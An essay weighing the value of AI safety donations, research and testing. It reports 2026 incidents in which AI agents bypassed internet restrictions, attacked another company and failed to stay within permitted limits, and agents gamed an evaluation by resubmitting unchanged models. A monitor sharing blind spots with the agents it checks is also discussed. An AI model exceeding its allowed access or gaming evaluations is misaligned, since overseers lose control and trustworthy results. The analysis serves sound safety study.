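A campaign can be good value even if its effect is too small to detect. Suppose donors spend $10 million on a campaign that makes a law 10 percentage points more likely to pass. Health charities could save 2,000 people with that money. For the campaign to do as well, the law would have to cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 410,000. Many people will find that plausible, but no study of the law could confirm or refute it.

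### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has also delayed its own work. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it paused more work on its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permitted limits.

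These decisions delayed the company's work, so they are stronger evidence of a change in behaviour than a published promise. It is harder to attribute them to safety donors or researchers. After its agents attacked another company, OpenAI had legal and commercial reasons to stop and look for the fault. METR and Redwood published their findings on 26 August, eight days after OpenAI announced the first pause, so the published reports could not have prompted it. The shelved release is better evidence for safety work, because a test found a problem and the company acted on it.

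Donors can help pay for outside scrutiny of this kind. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, whose chief scientist helped investigate the July attack.

A pause lowers the risk only if people use the time to make AI safer. If superintelligence would prevent all deaths, as Bostrom assumes, a two-week pause that delayed it by two weeks would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points to make up for the deaths in that time. A pause at one company might not delay superintelligence at all if its competitors carry on. It would then cause fewer deaths, but it may also do less for safety. Shelving a release keeps a model away from the public, but the company's own staff may keep using it, so some of the danger remains.

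### How safety work could backfire

Lifland was unsure whether past work on AI risk had been good overall, apart from efforts to bring new people into the field. One worry is that safety research speeds up AI development. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer but also easier to sell, and the income pays for more powerful models. People who worried about AI risk also helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, which now compete to build the most capable systems.

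Automated research could make this worse. Anthropic has released the software behind its automated safety researchers, and developers could adapt similar tools to make models more capable. Chen and colleagues worry that safety will improve more slowly than capability as the remaining faults become harder to test. A developer can quickly check whether a model has solved a mathematics problem, but a fault that appears only after an agent has worked for days takes days to observe.

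Even a small acceleration of AGI could cancel the benefit of safety work. Suppose the risk from AGI is 10% and researchers would reduce it by one percentage point in the next year. Bringing AGI forward by a single day then adds about 0.0027 percentage points of risk, which is more than the 0.0024 points that $1 billion of safety work must remove to match the health charities.

Supporters can reply that companies have such strong reasons to make AI useful that a few safety researchers hardly change the date. This is convincing for research the companies would have done anyway, but that research also adds little safety. Supporters can also reply that people alive today may gain from faster progress. If superintelligence would stop people dying, reaching it a day sooner would save about 170,000 lives, as many as cutting the risk of extinction by 0.0021 percentage points. That would offset most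 of the harm in the example. Someone who doubts that AI will extend life so much has little reason to count on this benefit.

Safety work can also make people too confident. Anthropic reviewed incidents involving its own models and found that its pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour that severe. Newer models misbehaved less often in a simulation of one incident, but still often enough to worry the company. Anthropic is cautious about applying these simulated results to real situations.

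A weak test can do harm if it leads a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a new system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a test catches half of all dangerous systems and passes every safe one. If the company would have released the system without a test, testing lowers the chance of a dangerous release from 20% to 10%. If the company would have held the system back without a test but will release it if it passes, testing raises that chance from zero to 10%. The second case is more likely if the company overrates the test. A system that passes still has an 11% chance of being dangerous, but a company that believes the test catches 95% of dangerous systems will put the chance at about 1%.

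Companies under competitive pressure seem more likely to release a system without a test than to hold it back indefinitely, so testing probably helps more often than it harms. Researchers can also reduce the danger by keeping some tests secret. Chen and colleagues did this and found that training against only one test did not improve results on others.

They also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. But the monitor that confirmed the cases ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which the agents also ran on. If the monitor and the agents share blind spots, the monitor could miss the cheating that matters most.

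Donors may also have their own interests. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI and biosecurity companies, so it could profit if policies it funds help them. To avoid this, it donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, according to Manifund.

### What donors and workers can measure

Nobody can observe a fall in extinction risk, so donors have to look for earlier signs that the work is useful. The amount a funder gives away is a poor sign. Coefficient Giving treats its rising budget as a sign that it is finding good opportunities, but the budget would also rise if the foundation had become less selective.

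A donor judging technical research can ask how much a method reduces a particular fault on tests its inventors have never seen, and whether the improvement lasts after more training. The donor can also ask whether a leading company has adopted the method, because a method that nobody uses cannot make AI safer, however well it scores. Even a widely used method adds little if every company was about to discover it anyway.

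Testing organisations can record their warnings and, after each serious incident, check whether anyone had predicted that kind of failure before release. A company would have good reason to trust the tests if they had warned of eight of the last ten incidents, but passing them should reassure nobody if they had warned of none. A donor could also follow the number of escapes per million test runs, as long as companies search equally hard each year, because a company that starts searching harder will find more escapes even if its systems have become safer.

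Useful measures of a law's effect include how quickly companies report incidents and whether companies or their regulators change anything in response. Before a vote, campaigners could also ask independent forecasters how likely the law is to pass with and without the campaign. Those forecasts would be uncertain, but a donor could compare many of them with the outcomes and learn which campaigners exaggerate their influence.

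A worker needs to know what would happen if someone else took the job. If the next-best candidate would do 90% as much, the worker adds only the remaining 10%, plus whatever good the other candidate does elsewhere. An employer can often estimate this better than an applicant. If a post has been empty for a year because nobody suitable applied, the next suitable person probably adds much more than 10%.
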